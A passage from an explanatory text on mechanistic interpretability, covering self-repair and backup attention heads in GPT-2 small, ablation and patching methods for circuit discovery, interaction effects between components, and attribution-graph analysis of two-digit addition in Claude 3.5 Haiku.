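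The weights support this account. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. To estimate how much of the head's behaviour the account explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They measured how far the model's predictions then moved from normal, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

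share explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (KL divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. This moves from a local account towards a global one, because it covers one head across the kind of text the model was trained on rather than on one task. It does not establish precisely when or how strongly the head acts in different contexts.

Copy suppression also explains part of the recovery after the name movers are removed. When nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. These heads can also compensate for each other. When 10.7 suppresses a word, less of the prediction remains for 11.10 to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more.

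Backup heads respond to the name movers' output in the opposite way, by attending less to the name. Without that output, they attend to the name more, and because they copy it instead of suppressing it, they raise its logit. It remained unclear exactly what backup heads respond to. Negative heads respond partly to the direction in the residual stream that represents the predicted word, but removing that direction had little effect on most backup heads.

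### Self-repair beyond this task

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads were a result of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary by finding similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without it. They tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts.

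*The Hydra Effect* compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. Ablation can also break whatever depends on the layer, so the researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was usually smaller.

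The difference came from two responses, which often followed the ablation of a single attention layer. A later attention layer contributed more, which is called the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

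Was this just a result of removing whole layers? Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models, using general text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. It was sometimes negligible, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

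Rushing and Nanda identified two causes. The first is normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller too, and the division enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

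Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or neuron has reacted. In many layers, this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, which Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough indication. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

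The second cause is a small number of neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the neuron that contributed most to repairing a particular head restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved in the repair varied with the text. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. A list of interactions compiled from a few prompts would therefore miss many of them.

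### Is repair an artefact of ablation?

Rushing and Nanda raised this objection to their own results. Ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce and that training never prepared it for. Their example is the rescaling, which follows from the arithmetic rather than being a learned response to damage. They suspected that more cases of repair would turn out to be by-products.

The objection doesn't rule out backup heads. Both teams replaced activations with values from other real text, which is milder than setting them to zero, and rescaling accounted for only part of the repair. Rushing and Nanda also found that backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated. They suggested that several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves less for the others. Consistent with this, backup heads began copying names when the researchers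 gave them the input that name movers normally read. However, the model did not seem to repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads, so the explanation may apply only to some functions.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the "repairing" components are doing what they always do. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is neutral between true and false, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. Within that range, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

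contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the response to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −1. In the intact model the contribution is 1 − 1 = 0, so the component looks inactive. With a neutral signal the contribution is 1, so the component looks like a backup that has just switched on, although its rule has not changed.

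Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those had a negative γ. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed a straight line, all with a negative γ. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes checked in the four larger models, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. But the interventions differed, and reversing a signal need not shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

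This evidence is narrow because it comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose components whose weights already linked them to words about truth or falsity. If the researchers are right, "repair" is a misleading name, but an account of the network still needs to include the counterweights, because they affect the model's answer even when nothing is ablated.

### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated much of the work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, treats every connection between two components as an edge in a graph, which gives GPT-2 small about 32,000 edges. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on one edge at a time with its value from a corrupted input. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently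 deletes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge.

ACDC has trouble with redundant mechanisms. If either of two edges is enough, ACDC deletes the first one it tests because that edge appears useless. The second then becomes essential, so ACDC keeps it. The final circuit works, but it contains only one of the two mechanisms, and which one depends on the order of testing.

ACDC also needs a separate run for each edge. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

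(corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the performance measure with respect to v's input)

The gradient measures how fast performance changes for a tiny change in v's input. The formula assumes that this rate stays the same for the full change, which can be badly wrong. Suppose performance equals x up to a limit of 1 and stays at 1 for any larger x. If x is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers performance from 1 to 0. But the gradient at x = 3 is zero, so the formula estimates an effect of zero.

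Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov addressed this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives the correct effect, −1.

Attribution methods of this kind and methods that learn which edges to switch off performed best when Mueller and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods in their 2025 MIB benchmark. But even a good estimate of each component's effect in the intact model is little help in identifying backups. On the name task, Gong and colleagues tested how well various scores ranked the eight known backup heads above other heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.581, while comparing each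 head's effect before and after removing the name movers scored 0.941.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

To score a circuit, researchers must choose whether to ablate whole components or single connections, at which positions, and what to replace them with. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders concluded in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that published scores depend on these choices as well as on the circuits, because the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

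To test the name circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three different names. This removes the information that a name has occurred twice, so the circuit has to detect the repetition itself. It keeps information about the sentence's grammar, so the circuit doesn't have to work that out. If they had averaged over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, the ablated heads could still have carried information about the repetition, and a circuit that couldn't detect it on its own might have scored too high.

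Zero ablation causes a different problem, because setting a neuron to zero can reverse its signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. The neutral value is 2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2 on the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, a signal for "false" twice as strong as the one from the actual false statement. If the two activations were 3 and 2.5, setting the neuron to zero would give λ = −11.

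## Measuring how components depend on one another

A component, such as a backup head, can matter a lot in one state of the network and very little in another. Researchers can measure this dependence by patching the component in both directions. The simplest case has two components, A and B, that feed one output. Each component has the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The output is either the sum of the two values (ADDER), 1 only if both are 1 (AND), or 1 if at least one is 1 (OR).

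| | ADDER | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both clean | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of noising A | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Effect of denoising A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Interaction (noising minus denoising) | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Effect of noising both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint effect minus the two separate noising effects | 0 | −1 | +1 |

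The two directions agree only for the ADDER. With AND, A has an effect only while B is clean, so the interaction is positive. With OR, A has an effect only while B is corrupted, so the interaction is negative. The last row shows the same dependence with the opposite sign. Removing both components of an OR does more damage than their separate effects suggest, and removing both components of an AND does less.

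### Sorting connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, treat the edges leading into a component as an AND, OR or ADDER gate to work out what circuit-finding methods miss. Noising can miss edges only in an OR gate, and denoising only in an AND gate.

How much a method misses depends on how it searches. Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two heads joined by an OR and ran three noising methods on it. ACDC and a method that learns which edges to keep each found only one of the two edges. Edge attribution patching found neither, because it estimates the effect of each edge while the other is intact.

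The gates also show why faithfulness and completeness favour different circuits. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs only one edge from each OR, since one is enough to produce the output. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every edge of each OR but only one edge of each AND. Favouring small circuits in a search therefore tends to exclude edges that the network uses, and which edges are excluded depends on the test.

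Their remedy is to run the search in both directions and add the two effects together. They then sort the edges by comparing the two searches:

- Edges that only noising finds belong to ANDs.
- Edges that only denoising finds belong to ORs.
- Edges that both find belong to ADDERs.

They tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found by the combined search hurt performance on the task more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. The combined circuits were also more reproducible. With the method that learns which edges to keep, two 1,000-edge circuits found from different random starting points on the name task differed on about 90 fewer edges when the search used both directions.

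The gates were consistent with the known name circuit. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, the name movers needed input from both S-inhibition heads and induction heads.

However, for two of the three search methods, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show their circuits are better. The sorting rule also depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges appear only there, and the rule mislabels them as AND. The researchers therefore assume the two circuits should have the same number of edges. But two circuits of equal size have equal numbers of edges outside their overlap, so the rule labels as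 many edges AND as OR, whatever the network contains.

### The interaction effect

Real components rarely behave like perfect gates, so a measure of degree is more useful than a label. Let Y(r, m) be the network's output, usually the logit difference, where m is the state of one component and r is the state of everything that bypasses it. Each is 1 if clean and 0 if corrupted. The effects of patching are then

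noising effect = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

denoising effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the denoising effect the pure effect. They define the interaction effect as

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

If we add the pure effect to the interaction, Y(0,1) and Y(0,0) cancel, which leaves

noising effect = pure effect + interaction

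Most researchers rank components by noising them, so their rankings include the interaction between components. This is hard to avoid in transformers, because the residual stream always carries information around any component they patch.

How large can the interaction be? Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it, and Ψ the function that the rest of the network applies to the residual stream. If Ψ is smooth, which it is for the standard parts of GPT-2 and similar models, then

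|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

The last factor is the curvature of the later computation, meaning how quickly its response to one change shifts as other things change. So the interaction is small if the two prompts produce similar activations, or if the later computation is nearly linear over the range between those activations.

For example, suppose Ψ squares the sum of the component's output and the bypass, and both go from 0 to 1. The interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, which equals the product of the two changes and the second derivative of the square, 1 × 1 × 2. If both go from 0 to 0.5, the interaction is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.5, a quarter as large. If Ψ triples the sum, the interaction is 0 for changes of any size.

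### How the prompts change the ranking

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models, once by noising and once by denoising, and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
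| Name task | The names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Name task | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name task | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Choosing a later year | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

We would expect this from the bound. The direction of patching hardly matters when the prompts are nearly identical, but when they differ more, it can affect which heads seem important. On these two tasks, the problem gets worse in larger models.

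Using very similar prompts can hide relevant heads, though. If the names only swap places, both sentences contain a repeated name, so patching can't show which heads detect the repetition. Ranking heads by noising would then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. With three unrelated names, the same method ranks one of these induction heads, head 5.5, second out of 144.

The bound also raises doubts about a common way of checking circuit-finding methods. Because nobody knows the complete circuit in a trained model, researchers often test their methods on programs that the Tracr compiler has translated into transformer weights. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components mostly add up. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component on any pair of inputs. A method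 could do well on these programs and still fail on a trained network, where interactions are common.

### What interactions show about the name circuit

The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small is a good test case because Wang and colleagues had already removed heads in groups, so the roles of many heads were known independently. The table shows six of these heads, with their average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 sentence pairs and their ranks out of 144.

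| Head | Role | Pure effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 | 0.11 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 | 1.21 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 | 1.08 (2) |
| 10.7 | Negative | −1.61 (144) | 0.37 | −1.25 (144) |

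Patching the clean output of head 9.9 into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than patching any other head. But corrupting head 9.9 in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. Corrupting head 9.6 in a clean run even raises the logit difference, which makes that head appear harmful.

The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them in a sentence with three different names has almost no effect, because there is no repetition for the other heads to use. Corrupting the same head in a clean run, however, can be very damaging.

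Each direction of patching therefore misses a different part of the circuit. Noising puts all nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads in the top 26, but ranks the four backup heads that behave most like name movers between 15 and 128. Denoising ranks those four between 4 and 12, but puts only one of the other nine heads in the top 26. A researcher who compares the two rankings can see that each is incomplete.

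These are averages, and the effects vary a lot from sentence to sentence. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect was larger than its average.

### Pairs, triples and larger groups

The interaction effect shows that a head depends on the rest of the network, but not which other heads it depends on. To find out, researchers have to patch heads together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

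effect of noising a set = sum of the separate noising effects + sum of the cross-interactions

Every pair, triple and larger group of components in the set has one cross-interaction. For a pair, it is the change in one component's noising effect once the other is removed (the last row of the first table).

Cross-interactions can be larger than a group's own effect. Corrupting the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the circuit alone caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. No single number can describe these heads' contribution, because they help the model in the first case and push it towards the wrong name in the second.

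Ablating components in pairs can also correct an existing account of a circuit. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small favours endings later than 32. The researchers who first analysed this task described the early MLP layers mainly as a chain in which each layer relies on the ones before it. In a pure chain, removing one layer should make the next less useful, so removing both should lower the score by less than the sum of the two separate drops. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This means each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

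Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads, has 523,776 pairs and more than 178 million triples. These counts leave out the MLP layers and treat each head as one unit across the whole text. If all cross-interactions were different and important, premise 4 (that the circuits and their interactions are few enough to describe) would fail even for a small model.

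In the name circuit, at least some cross-interactions follow a pattern. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that feed it repetition information have negative cross-interactions, as we would expect from an AND. The short description "the S-inhibition heads need this information" covers the sign of all 36, but not their strengths, which range from −0.004 to −0.503.

However, different mechanisms can produce the same sign. The eight pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a negative head have positive cross-interactions because the negative heads do less harm when an S-inhibition head is missing, rather than because of redundancy. Without head 8.6, for example, the noising effect of head 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62. This counts as an increase because the effect rises towards zero, just as it does when a backup head's effect grows from zero.

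We also can't tell from a head's overall interaction which heads it backs up. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have negative interactions, as expected for an OR relationship, but their effects hardly change when all three name movers are removed. Head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when they are removed. Researchers could discover this only by removing the name movers as a group.

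### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues reduce the number of combinations by asking a narrower question: if a known set of components fails, which others become more important? Their method, conditional co-ablation, takes a set S chosen by the researcher and gives every other component u the score

growth(u) = (size of u's effect with S removed) − (size of u's effect with S present)

They measure the size of an effect as the variance, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes caused by ablating u, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, since it leaves the probabilities the same.

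A simple example shows why researchers can't always find backups by studying the intact model. Suppose that

output = q + (1 − q) · b

where q is 1 if the main component is working and 0 if it isn't, and b is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it has been ablated. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. The effect of ablating b is zero, and so is the gradient, exactly as for a component with no connection to the output at all. Once q is 0, the output equals b, and ablating the backup destroys it. No score based on a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can separate the backup from the irrelevant component, however cleverly it combines them.

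The change in a component's effect also captures interactions of every size between u and S. When S is the three name movers, the seven interactions are three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Gong and colleagues prove that the change equals the sum of all seven, so they don't have to measure each one. Scoring all 141 remaining heads takes 284 runs over the set of prompts. But interactions with opposite signs can cancel, and the score doesn't show which of the seven mattered.

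Comparing each head's importance before and after removing the name movers scored 0.941 at picking out the eight documented backups in the name circuit (chance is 0.5). The best measure calculated from the intact model alone scored 0.665. Measuring each head only after the removal scored 0.758, because that also picks out heads that were already important before it.

Gong and colleagues checked whether any equally damaging removal would have revealed the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. When they kept the normalisation factor fixed, the score rose to 0.983, so the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda described was not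 the cause either.

Because only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups, a ranking score of 0.941 still leaves apparent false positives near the top. Average precision, which is stricter and depends mostly on the top of the list, was 0.557, compared with about 0.06 for a random order. But some of the apparent false positives may be real backups that the original researchers didn't list. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with only 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups instead.

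They also used a version of Wang and colleagues' completeness test to see whether the method could complete a circuit. When they removed the name movers, the response of a circuit without backups differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced this gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit.

This result is weaker evidence than the ranking. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced the gap even further, to 0.18. Gong and colleagues correctly reply that those heads behave less like the documented backups when ablated. But the heads they selected were only a little closer to the documented backups than random heads were in their effect on the logit difference (0.99 away, compared with 1.24). They were clearly closer in their effect on the full set of output probabilities.

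How far the method generalises is also uncertain. Across 12 tests covering four types of heads, the correlation between a head's growth and how much repair it carried out was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In eight other language models, adding the selected induction heads improved an incomplete circuit more than adding random heads did, but it beat adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight. Researchers must also find the main components before they can use the method.

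### Pinning witnesses

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, tried to account for interactions without choosing a set in advance, using an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to have made no difference. The usual solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, in which case the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw. The fact held fixed is called a witness.

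In a network, the witnesses are later components that researchers pin to their clean values so that they can't respond to the patch. Suppose a backup B switches on only when A is off, so that B = 1 − A, and the output is A + B. Removing A leaves the output at 1, because B switches on. If we pin B at its clean value of 0, removing A lowers the output from 1 to 0. Pinning doesn't help with an OR whose two parts are both already active, because B would be pinned at 1. In that case, researchers have to remove both parts together.

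The method therefore does both. It patches a set of components M, pins a set of later components W, and lets everything else respond:

effect of M given W = Y(M clean, W clean) − Y(M corrupted, W clean)

Averaging this over many choices of M and W gives the witness-integrated set effect. In the name circuit, ordinary noising gave the backup name movers a group effect of 0.74 and the main name movers 0.14. With witnesses, the main name movers had a group effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which fits their roles better.

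### Learning which sets to test

There are far too many sets to try them all, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed JuntaLearner, an algorithm that learns which ones are worth testing:

1. Give every head an adjustable number that controls how likely the algorithm is to select it. All heads start equal.
2. Draw several sets of a fixed size, patch each set into runs on clean prompts, and measure the effect. Optionally, pin some later heads as witnesses.
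3. Adjust the numbers so that heads in damaging sets become more likely to appear again.
4. Repeat with smaller sets. For GPT-2 small, the sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
5. Rank the heads by how consistently the adjustments favoured them during training.

The large sets can reveal heads that matter only together, and the smaller sets help separate the important members from the rest.

To evaluate the rankings, the researchers added two measures to faithfulness. The first is necessity, which they call "kill":

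kill = (damage from patching the circuit) / (damage from patching every head)

This can exceed 1. By the figures from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the 26-head name circuit would score 4.75/3.68, or about 1.29.

The second measure, called "net", is task specificity. It is the circuit's kill score on its own task, capped at 1, minus its average kill score on the other tasks, where negative scores count as zero. If removing a circuit scores 0.9 on its own task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four others, the average for the others is 0.1 and the net score is 0.8. Without such a measure, a method could do well by picking heads that every task relies on. One widely used attribution method did almost exactly this on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Removing its circuits was highly damaging on four of five tasks, but on three tasks the net score was negative, meaning that the removal harmed the other tasks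 more, on average, than the intended one.

The table shows average scores over five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The averages give extra weight to small circuits.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Task specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, default settings for each model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
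| Noising one head at a time, ranked by signed effect | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Noising one head at a time, ranked by size of effect | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Edge attribution patching, ranked by signed effect | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With its default settings, JuntaLearner is barely better than noising heads one at a time, which does not measure interactions between heads. Keeping the sign of each head's effect, which puts harmful heads last in the ranking, makes a much bigger difference. The tuned results look better, but the researchers chose the best of 24 to 76 settings for each task using the same scores they report, which biases those scores upward.

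This doesn't contradict the evidence that interactions are large. A method does well on these tests by finding a small set of heads that carries most of a behaviour, and single-head effects may be good enough for that. The tests don't measure what happens when a particular component fails, and conditional co-ablation had a clear advantage there. JuntaLearner's more practical benefit is speed on large models, because the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than testing every head.

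Testing sets has better support than pinning witnesses, the other idea behind the method. Training that started with large sets and shrank them improved all three estimated scores in all three models, compared with training on single heads throughout. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved task specificity but reduced necessity and faithfulness. The default settings for all three models pin no witnesses.

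Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-1.7B may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but they did not test this.

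## Addition in large language models: several partial methods at once

Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text can add two-digit numbers by running several partial methods in parallel. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, one path estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit, but neither gives the answer alone.

Most of this happens in the MLP layers, which the circuits in the last two sections either include as single units or leave out while the layers keep running. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to look inside these layers. The graphs show the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects on each other and on the output.

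### Replacing neurons with features

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to produce the same output as an MLP layer from the same input, using features that are easier to interpret. Training penalises it for having many features active at once.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one:

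a_k = JumpReLU(V_k x_k)

ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ} a₁ + W_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ. V and W are the transcoder's weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero.

The cross-layer design shortens the paths in the explanation. A model may strengthen the same information in layer after layer, which separate transcoders would show as a long chain of near-identical features. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, the separate transcoders had also shown features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across layers. The shorter graph leaves out this interaction, so it misrepresents the path from input to output if the model really works that way.

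Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

### How an attribution graph works

Errors in the replacement model build up from layer to layer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt:

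1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns and the factors it uses for normalisation. Hold both fixed.
2. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the MLP's real output minus the reconstruction. If the real value in some direction is 5 and the transcoder gives 4, the error term adds 1.
3. Calculate the effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the output.
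4. Prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the output.
5. Group related features by hand, then test the proposed mechanism by changing those features in the original model.

The error terms guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the matching output is not evidence that the explanation is right.

Holding the attention patterns and normalisation fixed makes the effects between features linear. If a head's attention weight stays at 0.7, doubling a feature simply doubles what the head passes on. So

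effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the total input to feature t is the sum of the effects from earlier features, input tokens and error terms. The only non-linear step left is the threshold that decides whether t is active.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers simplify the published diagrams further by hand.

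The table gives the main figures that Ameisen and colleagues report for how well the method matches the original models.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, 18-layer model | 11.5%, with 88 features active per token |
| Reconstruction error, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7%, with 235 features active per token |
| Influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens without starting at an error term (one example graph) | 61% |
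| Same graph, giving partial credit for each node's explained inputs | 80% |
| Rank correlation between a feature's predicted influence on another and the measured effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Similarity in direction between predicted and actual changes one layer after an intervention (1 is identical) | About 0.8 |

Predictions become much worse many layers after an intervention. The tests on particular prompts are also coarse. The researchers usually change whole groups of features, choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and keep attention patterns fixed. A successful test therefore supports a claim like "this group raises the logit of that answer", but it doesn't confirm every connection in the graph.

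### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

As with modular addition, researchers can run the model on every problem in a given range. Ameisen and colleagues did this for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted how active each feature was at the equals sign. In these plots, features that respond to the size of the sum appear as diagonal bands, and features that respond to last digits appear as grids.

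Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the resulting graph for "calc: 36+59=". On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths together activate features for a sum of 95.

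The table shows which answers each path does not rule out. The range for the size estimate is illustrative, because the features have no sharp cutoffs.

| Path | Result | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | The sum ends in 5 | 5, 15, 25, … 195 (20 answers) |
| Size | The sum is near 92 | 88 to 97, if the estimate is accurate to within about five |
| Both | | 95 |

Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate is enough if it narrows the sum to such a range. Knowing only that one number is in the thirties and the other in the fifties puts the sum between 80 and 98, which includes both 85 and 95. The size path has to be precise enough to distinguish between them, which people do by working out whether to carry a 1.

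Two interventions give good evidence that the paths for the sum's size and its last digit are separate. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the features for the last digit of the sum weakened, while the size path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. Reversing the features for a low-precision size disrupted the estimate but didn't affect the last digit.

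The exact answers are harder to explain. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The "near 92" feature can't explain why the tens digit stayed at 9 in the first test, because 88 is closer to 92 than 98 is. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to other signals about size, and their graph does include a path of intermediate precision.

### Why the model needs a lookup table

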